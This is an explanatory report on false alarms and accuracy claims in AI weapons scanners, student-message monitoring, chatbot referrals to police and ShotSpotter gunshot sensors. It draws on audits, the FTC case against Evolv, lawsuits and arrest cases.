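Omnilert also advertised "unparalleled reliability" and said its system could detect firearms "before a shot is fired", according to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026). Neither phrase is specific enough for a buyer to check. The Antioch system was running on the day of the shooting but raised no alert before the gunfire, and Omnilert has said the gunman was too far from the cameras. Henin alleges that the company should have warned schools about such limits, and that before the shooting its website didn't mention false alarms either.

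The failure-to-warn claim could succeed even if the software worked as designed, and a successful claim would give vendors a strong reason to publish their products' weaknesses. Omnilert reportedly removed the references to reliability after the shooting and added that false alerts are possible. Henin's lawyers treat the change as an admission, but courts generally don't accept such later improvements as proof of liability, because doing so might discourage companies from making them.

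Omnilert has since published a comparison of its product with ZeroEyes'. Omnilert argues that its own software resolves most doubts before a person looks, while ZeroEyes leaves more to its analysts, but it gives no detection rate or false positive rate for either product. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's reviewers still rejected 24 of every 25 objects that the software flagged. Without the same figure for ZeroEyes, a buyer can't tell whose software filters better.

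A system's confidence score may not match how often its alerts are right. International Business Times' *AI Flagged Doritos Bag As Gun With 90% Confidence* (2026) took the score in its headline from the Kenwood students' lawsuit. To check whether such scores are accurate, which engineers call checking their calibration, Omnilert would have to collect every image from schools that scored around 90% and count how many showed a gun.

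### "It is a real threat"

ZeroEyes tells customers that its analysts filter out false positives, so when an alert arrives "it is a real threat that requires a response". SEN News' *ZeroEyes AI Weapons Detection Identifies Weapons Threats* repeats the company's claim that zero false alarms reach customers. The claim is untrue in the ordinary sense of "false alarm", because schools in Clute, Texas, and Oviedo, Florida, locked down over alerts when there was no gunman.

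The claim holds only if such alerts don't count as errors, and ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo said the Florida clarinet alert was not an error. ZeroEyes could test whether its analysts are right to forward such images by showing the images to outside experts and counting how often the experts agree. But a school also needs to know how often alerts bring police to a student who has no weapon, and it can't learn that from a vendor that counts those cases as successes.

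### Testing on the vendor's own data

Evolv's *EVLV Q4 2025 Earnings Call* describes how the company tests new software on "real, not simulated scans" from its customers. At the end of 2025, its 8,000 scanners were screening more than 4 million people a day. These scans are a good way to measure false alarms because nearly everyone screened is unarmed and carrying their usual belongings. At that scale, each additional percentage point in the false positive rate means about 40,000 more people stopped every day.

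Records of ordinary scans are a poor way to measure detection. If a scanner misses a pistol and nobody finds it, the scan goes into the records as a harmless bag. Checked against those records, a better program that flagged the pistol would seem to have made a false alarm. Evolv therefore also needs scans of people it knows are carrying weapons.

In *What Should You Expect From Our Gun Detection Technology?*, ZeroEyes presents its ownership of every labelled image behind its software as protection against copyright lawsuits. That ownership would be a weakness if the company also drew its test images from the same collection, because the test would resemble the training. The detectors in *CCTV-Gun* did far worse on footage from collections they hadn't trained on, so someone other than the vendor should choose the test footage.

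### The case against Evolv

On 26 November 2024 the FTC, which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, filed a complaint against Evolv together with a settlement. All five commissioners voted to do so. The table lists the main claims the FTC challenged and what it alleged about each.

| What Evolv claimed | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| Express detects all weapons | It did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings |
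| It ignores harmless items, which visitors can leave in their pockets and bags | It flagged laptops, binders and water bottles, and Evolv advised schools to divert such items by hand |
| It raises fewer false alarms than metal detectors | At higher settings, the false positive rate reached 50% |
| It cuts labour costs by 70% | Evolv warned that its more sensitive setting might require extra staff |
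| A "fully independent third party" had validated it | Evolv helped design the university centre NCS4's test and remove negative findings from the report |

The court approved the FTC's settlement with Evolv on 5 December 2024. Under the order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv neither admits nor denies the allegations. It may make claims about weapons detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results only if they are not misleading and it already has sound evidence for them. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts.

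The order doesn't set a minimum accuracy or require Evolv to publish its evidence, so a school may not see the test behind a claim even when Evolv can support it. The order binds only Evolv, although the law against deceptive advertising applies to its competitors too.

Evolv replied that the FTC had not challenged the basic effectiveness of its technology. That fits the order, which leaves the company free to sell the same scanner, but it is harder to reconcile with the complaint, which alleged that the scanner didn't reliably detect guns at average settings. Evolv settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

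### Why schools got an exit but no refund

The order also required Evolv to let some school customers cancel their contracts. The commissioners disagreed about this part because of a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The court held that the section of the law the FTC was using allows injunctions (orders to do or stop doing something) but not the recovery of money.

*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supported the complaint but argued that a right to cancel rewrites a contract and works like a refund, since the customer avoids payments it had agreed to make. Ferguson thought the FTC was "on the very edge of its authority" but accepted the right to cancel. In his view, it only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts it had won by deception, and it returned no money already paid. Under either view, schools couldn't use this case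 to recover what they had spent on scanners that kept stopping students with laptops.

The cancellation offer covered schools and districts that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded those that had first run a trial of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or deployed additional scanners more than 45 days after their first. Evolv (2025) reported that five of the 65 eligible customers cancelled, giving up 24 of the 237 scanners involved. Four others bought a total of ten more.

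This result favours Evolv, particularly as the offer excluded many of the customers most likely to be satisfied, such as those that had tried the scanner first or later expanded. But a district that cancelled would have saved only its future fees, about $18,500 per scanner per year by Evolv's figures, and would have had to replace the scanners or explain to parents why it had removed them. Keeping a scanner also doesn't show that it works well, since a school seldom learns about a gun the scanner missed.

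### Since the order

Evolv had to send the FTC a sworn compliance report in December 2025. Neither Evolv nor the FTC appears to have published it, and the FTC has announced no further action against Evolv. The agency's case page, *Evolv Technologies*, still lists the case as pending. Evolv may be complying fully, or the agency may not be checking closely. At a Baltimore City Council hearing on Evolv and Omnilert in January 2026, Councilman Mark Conway said that enforcement agencies like the FTC had "been hollowed out", according to The Kansas City Defender.

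In one sales document, Evolv is now far more candid than it was in the advertising that the FTC challenged. The document estimates that Evolv's highest setting would flag 60% of entries at one school if students carried their bags through, but it still leaves out detection rates. The company has kept growing despite the case, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports that it added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026.

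### What a SAFETY Act designation certifies

ZeroEyes calls its designation under the SAFETY Act "the best validation metric in the industry". Congress passed the law in 2002 to encourage companies to sell anti-terrorism products despite the risk of ruinous lawsuits after an attack. Companies apply for the designation to the Department of Homeland Security, which considers, among other things, whether the product is useful and effective and whether the company would not sell it without legal protection.

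If terrorists attack a place that uses a designated product, victims can sue the seller only in federal court. They can't win punitive damages, and the seller's total liability can't exceed the amount of insurance that the Department of Homeland Security requires it to carry. These limits apply only if the department's secretary decides that the event was an act of terrorism. They wouldn't protect a vendor from a lawsuit over a false alarm. They would cover a school shooting only if the secretary decided that it was an act of terrorism.

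The law also has a higher level, certification, which the department can grant only if it concludes that the product will perform as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe. Vendors of gun detectors usually advertise designation, which doesn't require that conclusion.

ZeroEyes says the review for DHS SAFETY Act designation covers how a company builds its software, collects its data and manages its system. But designation can't help a school choose between the main products, because ZeroEyes, Omnilert and Evolv all have it. Evolv's X-ray machine for bags received it too, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026). Omnilert has the designation even though its system missed a pistol in Nashville and raised an alert over a bag of chips in Maryland.

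### The figures a buyer needs

Good accuracy figures matter more as governments consider making schools buy detectors. In March 2026, lawmakers in at least three states were considering bills to require weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools, according to Blad. A school or state could ask each vendor for the following.

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Alerts to customers, divided into real weapons, replicas, harmless objects and unresolved cases | Precision, with or without replicas |
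| False alarms per 1,000 entries for a scanner, or per camera per month, at a similar school | How much work and disruption to expect |
| Share of staged guns and knives detected at the same sensitivity setting, with the number of attempts | Detection rate, and how far to trust it |
| Weapons that customers later learned the system had missed | Whether the staged tests were too easy |
| Time from a weapon's appearance to the alert, including human review | Whether the alert would arrive early enough to help |

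ZeroEyes points out that false positives vary greatly with how much people move in front of the cameras, so the comparison has to be with a similar school.

Vendors already hold some of this information. ZeroEyes says that for ZeroEyes One, its product for small sites, it stores images of both true and false positives and can provide "forensic false positive reports". San Jose, California, requires its police to disclose accuracy data for their gunshot detectors, and appears to be the only city that does, according to Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling*. A school district could make the same disclosure a condition of its contract, preferably before signing, because Evolv's subscriptions typically last four years.

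## Can software that reads messages tell a joke or a story from a threat?

A guard can open a bag flagged by a scanner and find that the object was a laptop. But when software flags a message about killing someone, the words are there, and no search can show what the writer meant by them. Schools monitor messages because some students write about suicide or violence before they act, and AI chat services such as ChatGPT scan conversations for similar reasons. Here, a false alarm is an alert about someone who posed no danger to themselves or anyone else, whether or not anyone acted on the alert.

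### From the keyboard to the school office

Thousands of American school districts monitor what students write on school accounts and devices, according to Lurye. About 1,500 of them are Gaggle customers, New West Record reports, and Lightspeed, GoGuardian and Securly sell similar products.

Some of this software catches text the writer never sent. At a school in West Palm Beach, Florida, two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Lightspeed's software had already picked it up, and "they were taken away like five minutes later," a student journalist told Lurye.

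A word list is the simplest way to find worrying text. The software flags anything that contains a listed phrase, so a list that includes "kill" also flags "I'd kill for a pizza". A language classifier learns from messages that people have labelled as worrying or harmless. It scores the whole passage, so it can learn that the pizza sentence is usually innocent. The operator then sets a threshold score for flagging text, as with a camera. Some vendors also employ reviewers, who read flagged text and decide whether to contact the school or, in an emergency, the police.

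Gaggle doesn't disclose how its AI works, according to EFF, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular mistake came from a crude list, a badly trained classifier or a hurried reviewer.

### Words that match and intentions that don't

Several kinds of harmless writing contain the same words as threats. The table gives typical cases and the information that would usually show they are harmless.

| Harmless text | Why it resembles a threat | What would clear it up |
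|---|---|---|
| A joke between friends | It may name a victim and a day | The messages just before it |
| A short story or song lyric | It may describe a killing in the first person | The assignment, or the rest of the song |
| Talk about a video game | Players plan to shoot one another | Knowing that they are playing a game |
| A quotation, such as a student reporting someone else's threat | It repeats the threat word for word | Who wrote the words first |

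A word list uses none of this information. A modern language model that read the whole conversation could use much of it, and would probably recognize most lyrics and game talk. But the monitoring software may see only part of the exchange, because the game is on a phone or the joke began in the corridor. Even the whole conversation can't separate a joke from a plan if the writer left no sign of which it is.

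Fiction can raise alarm even when a person reads it. A school in Vancouver, Washington, called a student named Bryn to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an Associated Press and Seattle Times investigation republished by Value The Markets. Bryn was glad the school was being careful but thought its reaction could be "a bit much".

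Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 of the district's students in a year, about 10% of its enrolment. At Bryn's school, which specializes in the arts, it flagged about one in four. Arts students may need help more often, or may write more on their school accounts. But the software could also produce this gap by reacting to stories, poems and artwork.

### How many alerts come to nothing

The best figures on false alarms come from school districts that kept their own records. According to data that the Associated Press obtained through a public records request, school officials in Lawrence, Kansas, dismissed almost two thirds of the more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle reported in ten months. Homework accounted for about a quarter of the dismissed incidents. Staff thought a little over 400 incidents deserved attention.

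The district later adjusted the software's settings to reduce false alerts. It's unclear whether the change also hid messages that staff would have wanted to see. Nobody has a list of the students in trouble whom Gaggle failed to flag, so its detection rate is unknown.

Several current and former students sued the district in 2025 over what they call "drag-net searches and seizures", the Lawrence Journal-World reported. They allege that Gaggle labelled art photos and casual messages as child pornography or threats, and that it blocked an email requesting records, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1213*. School board member Anne Costello had defended the software before the lawsuit was filed, saying, "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good." The district declined to comment on the lawsuit.

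In Polk County, Florida, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations under a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk. So about one alert in seven led officials to conclude that a student might be in serious danger. Polk has more than 100,000 students but received fewer alerts in four years than Lawrence did in ten months, so its count probably includes only alerts serious enough to reach safety officers.

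A hospitalization doesn't prove that the alert was right or that the student benefited. Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

Gaggle makes a much larger claim in its marketing, that it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023, nearly four for each district that uses it. EFF calls the metrics behind this figure "shaky" and notes that the company designed them. To count lives saved, Gaggle would need to know what each student would have done if nobody had stepped in. ZeroEyes declines to make that kind of claim about its apprehensions.

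School staff can find even a false alert useful. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in Vancouver, said alerts give her a chance to meet and build relationships with students she doesn't know. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed says its software helps understaffed schools to be "proactive rather than punitive". Both arguments are reasonable if the alert leads to a conversation and the student is willing to have it. But a student who has learned that the school reads everything may stop writing honestly.

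False alarms also leave records. Gaggle saved screenshots of whatever had set off each alert, and Vancouver officials gave reporters links to them without realizing that the files had no password protection. In some of the screenshots, students described suicide attempts.

### Arrests over jokes

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through her school email account. They had teased her about her tanned complexion and called her "Mexican", although she isn't. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's."

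Her mother, Lesley Mathis, called the comment "wrong" and "stupid" but said that in context it wasn't a threat. In a lawsuit against the school system, the family says that officials interrogated and strip-searched the girl, and that her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, ordered a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

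Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the product is meant to find early warning signs so that adults can step in before the police need to, and that the school hadn't used it that way. But a Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately, so a school that reads a message as such a threat can't leave it to counsellors alone.

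A 13-year-old at Southwestern Middle School in DeLand, Florida, asked ChatGPT on a school computer "how to kill my friend in the middle of class". Gaggle, which was monitoring the computer, sent an alert directly to the police officer assigned to the campus, according to Euronews (2025), and police arrested the boy and took him to jail. He said he was "just trolling" a friend who had annoyed him, Gizmodo reports. The Volusia County Sheriff's Office called it "another 'joke' that created an emergency on campus".

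This alert is easier to defend than the one in Tennessee. The question named a kind of victim and a place, no earlier banter explained it, and few schools would want software that ignored it. The arrest is harder to defend, since staff could have questioned the boy and checked whether he had a weapon before anyone took him to jail.

The same arrangement can also stop a student who may be dangerous. In the same county, a 15-year-old typed on his school laptop that he would bring a gun to school and shoot another student, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *2 Florida students accused of school threats blamed them on bullying*. Gaggle alerted the school's deputy, who had him detained before he boarded the bus home.

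Social media companies can start the same chain of events. Lurye describes a girl in Florida who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours.

### Where a joke can be a crime

Calling the message a joke may not help the student, because some laws punish the threat itself. Tennessee requires felony charges for threats of mass violence at schools whether or not they are credible. In Florida, a written threat to kill is a felony. Deputies there arrested two high-school students over a group chat in which one said he was bringing an AK-47 to school, after confirming that he had no access to any firearm, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *2 Taylor High School students arrested for threats to kill*. Other people, not software, had reported the chat.

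The US Constitution limits these laws. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. They don't have to show that the speaker planned to carry out the threat. A joke can therefore still be a crime if the speaker ignored that risk, and a court usually considers the speaker's state of mind only after the arrest.

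### When chatbots report their users

People often use chatbots to write thrillers or act out scenes, and a user in a role play may write "I wait in the car park with the rifle" for the same reason a novelist would. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists fiction among the ordinary ways in which people discuss violence with ChatGPT. It also describes how the company looks for real plans:

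1. Automated tools, including classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models, flag conversations or accounts.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material with the surrounding conversation. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for a closer look.
3. For a small number of cases, staff investigate further and assess the risk against set criteria, with help from mental health experts when a case is difficult.
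4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI doesn't normally report users who threaten only themselves, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*.

The number of innocent people reported to the police can depend heavily on how accurately reviewers judge the messages that software flags. Suppose, for example, that 500 million people use a chatbot, that 500 of them are planning an attack, and that 5 million write violent fiction. Software that flags 90% of the planners and 1% of the writers would flag 450 planners and 50,000 writers. If reviewers then mistook 1 in 100 of those writers for planners, they would report 500 innocent people, more than the 450 real planners flagged. If they mistook 1 in 1,000, they would report 50.

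Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a broader rule. According to *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026), its privacy policy lets it share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa criticizes the company for not publishing its threshold for reporting a conversation.

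### The account OpenAI didn't report

In June 2025 a Canadian user described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and about a dozen employees discussed it. Some saw the messages as warning signs, but managers decided not to tell the police, according to The Decoder. OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the same user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, according to Mother Jones (2026).

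OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. Reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning", which was then the test for a referral. The company had since loosened its criteria so that it could report someone who hadn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. It would now report the same account. When Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed, OpenAI didn't answer.

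Under the new rule, the company would have reported this user to the police, but the rule also covers everyone else who writes similar things. If 1,000 people had written such scenes and one was planning a shooting, reporting them all would have sent police to 999 harmless people. The best argument for reporting them is that the police may know things the company doesn't. Officers in Tumbler Ridge already knew about other worrying behaviour by the shooter, and the chats might have changed how seriously they took it.

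Legal pressure on OpenAI has favoured more reporting. Plaintiffs have filed 37 lawsuits in California over a school shooting in Canada, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026). Florida has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT because a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025 allegedly used it to help plan the attack, according to WYSU's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, argues that proposals to restrict access to chatbots would leave a gap because they don't specify what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour.

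More reporting also draws objections. When OpenAI described its referral policy in 2025, Futurism asked how the company would stop someone from impersonating another person and typing violent threats to send armed police to that person's home.

### What happened to the people reported

In at least one case, a threat reported by an AI company seems to have been real. In March 2026 a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often went and described waiting for her in the car park of a sports centre. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none, which suggests that someone can invent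 part of a plan and still be dangerous.

On 3 April 2026, after a warning from the FBI, an elite police unit in Strasbourg, France, arrested a 37-year-old man who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions, according to Particle.news' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg*. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and authorities then hospitalized him against his will. If the alert was meant to find an armed attacker, it was a false alarm, though it may have found a person in crisis.

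In Florida, prosecutors have charged a woman with a felony over what she typed to Claude. She allegedly wrote on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and said the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's reviewers reported her. According to the sheriff, she later said she uses AI like a "diary". A diary can contain violent fantasies that the writer never means anyone to read, but the mention of a new gun gave the reviewers good reason to report her without waiting.

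Police may also receive only part of a conversation. Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days over ChatGPT conversations in which he allegedly planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. His lawyer says he is innocent and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Investigators need both sides to recognize a role play, since the replies would show whether the chatbot was playing a character.

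These cases became public because of arrests, so they can't show how often the companies are wrong. A user whom police visited and quickly cleared would rarely make the news.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, about two a day. It says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", but Rijo notes that it hasn't published how many led to arrests or charges, or how many conversations it examined. Without the outcomes, nobody can calculate the precision of the referrals. Users can appeal against OpenAI's enforcement decisions, such as bans, but an appeal would come too late for someone the police had already arrested.

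OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, though it hasn't promised to include error rates. It is also letting ChatGPT end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. Ending a novelist's chat by mistake would interrupt their work, a much smaller harm than a police raid.

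## Why do fireworks set off gunshot sensors?

A person who checks a gunshot alert has only a few seconds of sound, while reviewers at OpenAI can read a whole conversation before they call the police. SoundThinking makes ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that listens for gunfire in more than 170 cities, according to its statement *Misinformation in the NYC Comptroller's Report*. Here, a false alarm is an alert that reached the police when nobody had fired a gun, whether or not anyone could prove it. All the alerts counted below had passed human review.

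### From a bang to a patrol car

Each sensor is a microphone that records the exact time of a sudden loud noise. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so if a bang reaches one sensor a second before another, the source is 343 metres closer to the first. The points on a map that fit that description form a curve. A third sensor gives a second curve, and the bang came from a place where the two cross. ShotSpotter also uses the direction from which the sound reaches each sensor, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). New York's contract requires the system to locate a shot to within 25 metres, a distance that sound covers in 0.07 seconds, so an echo can easily throw off the estimate.

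Software discards noises that clearly aren't gunfire. A SoundThinking employee listens to the rest, looks at the shape of the sound wave and either dismisses the noise or alerts the police. The company aims to finish within 60 seconds, and in New York in June 2023 its alerts took 43 seconds on average. Dispatchers needed another 50 seconds to send officers, who arrived three minutes later.

### Why a firework sounds like a gun

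A gunshot, a firecracker and a backfiring car all release hot gas suddenly, which makes a short, loud pulse of pressure. A gun's gas comes from burning powder, a firecracker's from a bursting paper tube, and a backfire's from unburnt fuel that ignites in the exhaust. The pulses differ in detail near the source, but much of that detail is lost after they travel a few hundred metres and echo off buildings several times.

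SoundThinking acknowledged in 2014 that fireworks can cause false positives, because they are as abrupt as gunshots and carry as far. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, also lists traffic and construction equipment as causes.

Reviewers can also listen for rhythm, since a string of firecrackers usually goes off less evenly than shots from a pistol, but this doesn't help with a single bang. A bullet that flies faster than sound makes its own sharp crack, but some handgun bullets are too slow to do so.

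### What police find when they arrive

Chicago's inspector general examined every alert that police answered between January 2020 and May 2021, using the city dispatch centre's records of how officers closed each case. The gun crimes officers recorded included 1,622 cases of reckless firing and 242 murders.

The New York City comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that police had confirmed only 20% of alerts as shootings in July 2022 and 17% in September 2022. From January to June 2023, they confirmed between 8% and 13% each month. Police could confirm a shooting with a gun, a shell casing, video, a witness, a victim, an arrest or a 911 call.

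| | Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | New York, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that police answered | 50,176 | 940 |
| Police found evidence of a gun crime or shooting | 4,556 (9%) | 122 (13%) |
| Police decided it was something else, such as firecrackers | Not counted separately | 47 (5%) |
| Police found no such evidence | 37,274 (74%) | 771 (82%) |
| No recorded outcome | 8,346 (17%) | 0 |

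Most of these alerts are neither proven nor disproven. Precision in New York that month was between 13%, if all 771 unconfirmed alerts were false alarms, and 95%, if all were real shots.

Police may find no evidence after either a gunshot or a firecracker. A revolver doesn't eject its casings, someone who fires a pistol can pick up the casings, and witnesses may refuse to talk. A firecracker may leave only scraps of paper that an officer with a torch won't notice. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* makes the point about gunshots and objects to critics who treat every unconfirmed alert as false. The objection is correct, although the inspector general had not called those alerts false. Missing evidence also doesn't show that a shot was fired.

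The company also argues that an alert, with its recording, time and location, is "digital evidence" of gunfire. The recording is useful, but the reviewer relied on it to decide that the sound was gunfire, so it can't independently confirm that decision.

SoundThinking points out that officers have the same trouble finding evidence after a 911 call. Neither audit compared sensor alerts with 911 calls reporting gunfire. If police confirm a similar share of each, the sensors are probably about as reliable as people's ears. A city could also fire guns into a bullet trap and set off fireworks at times known only to the testers, then count the alerts. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* argues that the company has largely skipped this kind of validation.

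A cruder check is to compare alerts by month. If fireworks regularly fooled the reviewers, the share of alerts with evidence of a gun crime should fall around 4 July, when Americans set off the most fireworks. In Chicago, the share was 8.1% in June 2020 but 10.5% in July, above the average. In New York, July 2022 had the highest share of any month the auditors sampled. Shootings often increase in summer too, which could hide the effect, and SoundThinking may have set a stricter threshold around the holiday. Still, there is no sign in these figures that fireworks overwhelmed the system.

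### Where the 97% comes from

SoundThinking advertises 97% accuracy and a 0.5% false positive rate, and it paid the consulting firm Edgeworth Economics to check both figures. The firm's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) found 97.63% accuracy and a 0.36% false positive rate for 2022, when SoundThinking sent out 270,367 alerts.

This "false positive rate" seems to be the share of alerts that are false, not the share of harmless noises that trigger an alert. If so, it implies that more than 99% of alerts are real, a far higher share than the city audits could confirm.

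The difference comes mainly from what each side counts. Edgeworth counted an error only if a customer had reported it and SoundThinking had agreed after a review. An unconfirmed alert counts as correct unless someone reports it, and an officer who finds an empty street usually has nothing definite to report. In New York, officers judged 47 of 940 alerts in June 2023 to be unfounded. That is 5%, ten times the advertised rate, and it excludes the 771 unconfirmed alerts. The police may not have reported all 47 to the company, or New York may be worse than other cities.

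Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) tested whether customers who seldom report errors had distorted the 97% accuracy figure. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when the 10% of customers who reported least were left out, so a few silent customers aren't responsible for the 97%. The test can't reveal errors that hardly any customer is able to identify.

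### A contract that ignores false alarms

New York's contract sets a target of 90% and scores the system with this formula:

score = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The formula counts every alert as a success, so false alarms raise the score. In December 2022 the system sent 143 alerts in Manhattan, missed 10 shootings and wrongly dismissed 8, for a score of 89%. Another 100 false alerts set off by fireworks would have raised the score to 93%, above the target.

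The formula also makes the detection rate look better than it is, because it counts all alerts, confirmed or not, but only the missed shootings that police learned about. In 2022 the system sent 1,518 alerts in Manhattan and missed 213 shootings, which gives a score of 88%. If police confirmed 8% to 20% of those alerts, the range the auditors found citywide, the system reported 121 to 304 confirmed shootings, and its detection rate for confirmed shootings was 36% to 59%. Manhattan scored lowest of the five boroughs. SoundThinking blamed noise and dense buildings, and moved and replaced sensors there. By early 2023 all five boroughs scored above 90%.

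The New York City Comptroller complained in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) that the contract gives the company no incentive to reduce false positives. SoundThinking replied that its contracts contain performance standards and penalties. Both statements are accurate, because the penalties apply when the system misses, misclassifies or mislocates gunfire and do not cover false alarms. A city might reasonably care more about errors in detecting real gunfire, since a missed shooting can leave a victim without help, but the resulting score does not measure how often alerts are right.

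### Shootings that nobody called in

The strongest argument for the sensors is that people often don't report gunfire. In June 2023, New York received no 911 call about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. About one alert in 28 that month was for a confirmed shooting that police might otherwise have missed.

SoundThinking often cites a higher figure, that more than 80% of gunfire goes unreported. This comes from a 2016 Brookings Institution study of Washington, DC, which found 911 calls for only 12.4% of incidents. The study used ShotSpotter data to count gunfire, so any firework the system mistook for a gun was counted as unreported gunfire. The New York figure instead understates how much gunfire goes unreported, because a 911 call is one way to confirm a shooting.

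Officers also reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute 38 seconds faster than 911 calls about outdoor shots. The police said the real advantage was larger because callers hesitate before they dial. But the auditors estimated that unconfirmed and unfounded alerts took up 427 hours of officers' time in June 2023, assuming one officer responded to each. The police replied that officers already on patrol handle the alerts, so the work causes no overtime.

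It is harder to tell how many lives the alerts save. SoundThinking says that, in the period Chicago's inspector general studied, ShotSpotter led police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom nobody had reported to 911. SoundThinking's *Gunshot Detection Technology* claims only 400 victims "found & received aid" in Chicago over five years. The lower figure probably leaves out victims who were beyond help or didn't need it, but the company doesn't explain the difference.

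Studies of the sensors' effects on crime and policing have been less favourable. A 2020 study in St. Louis found that police responses to reported gunshots rose by 80% after the sensors arrived, with no significant fall in crime. A study of 68 large American counties found no significant effect on gun homicides. A Detroit study cited in a University of Michigan (2026) brief found no effect on arrests for homicides or non-fatal shootings. Even a perfectly accurate sensor might fail to reduce crime, so these results are only weak evidence about false alarms.

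### The boy with the fireworks

On 25 January 2024, three Chicago police officers drove to a residential street on the South Side to answer a ShotSpotter alert. They saw a boy standing near a house. As one officer got out of the car, there was a loud bang, and the officer fired in the boy's direction. The shot missed. The bang was a firework, and police recovered no weapon, according to the Civilian Office of Police Accountability's *COPA Releases Video & Other Material From Officer-Involved Shooting* (2024).

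The Chicago Tribune (2024) reported that fireworks probably set off the original alert too. If so, the sensors, the reviewer and the officer all mistook a firework for a gun, and the sensors' mistake made the officer's more likely. Chicago's rules told officers answering an alert to expect that a gunman might still be there. Hochhauser, a legal intern at EFF, which wants cities to drop ShotSpotter, writes that police first said they had fired at a man who had shot at them.

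Like crime forecasts, alerts can influence how officers treat people even when no new alert has sounded. Chicago's inspector general read 72 reports of police stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match an alert in the dispatch records. In ten of them, officers gave the number of alerts in the area as a reason for stopping or searching someone. One man shouted obscenities at officers, who saw something heavy in his pocket. They patted him down, partly because of "many shot spotter alerts" nearby, and found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest, of a man who had run from officers and thrown a loaded gun onto a roof. Any false alarms in an area add to suspicion of everyone who lives there.

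### Dropping the sensors, and wanting them back

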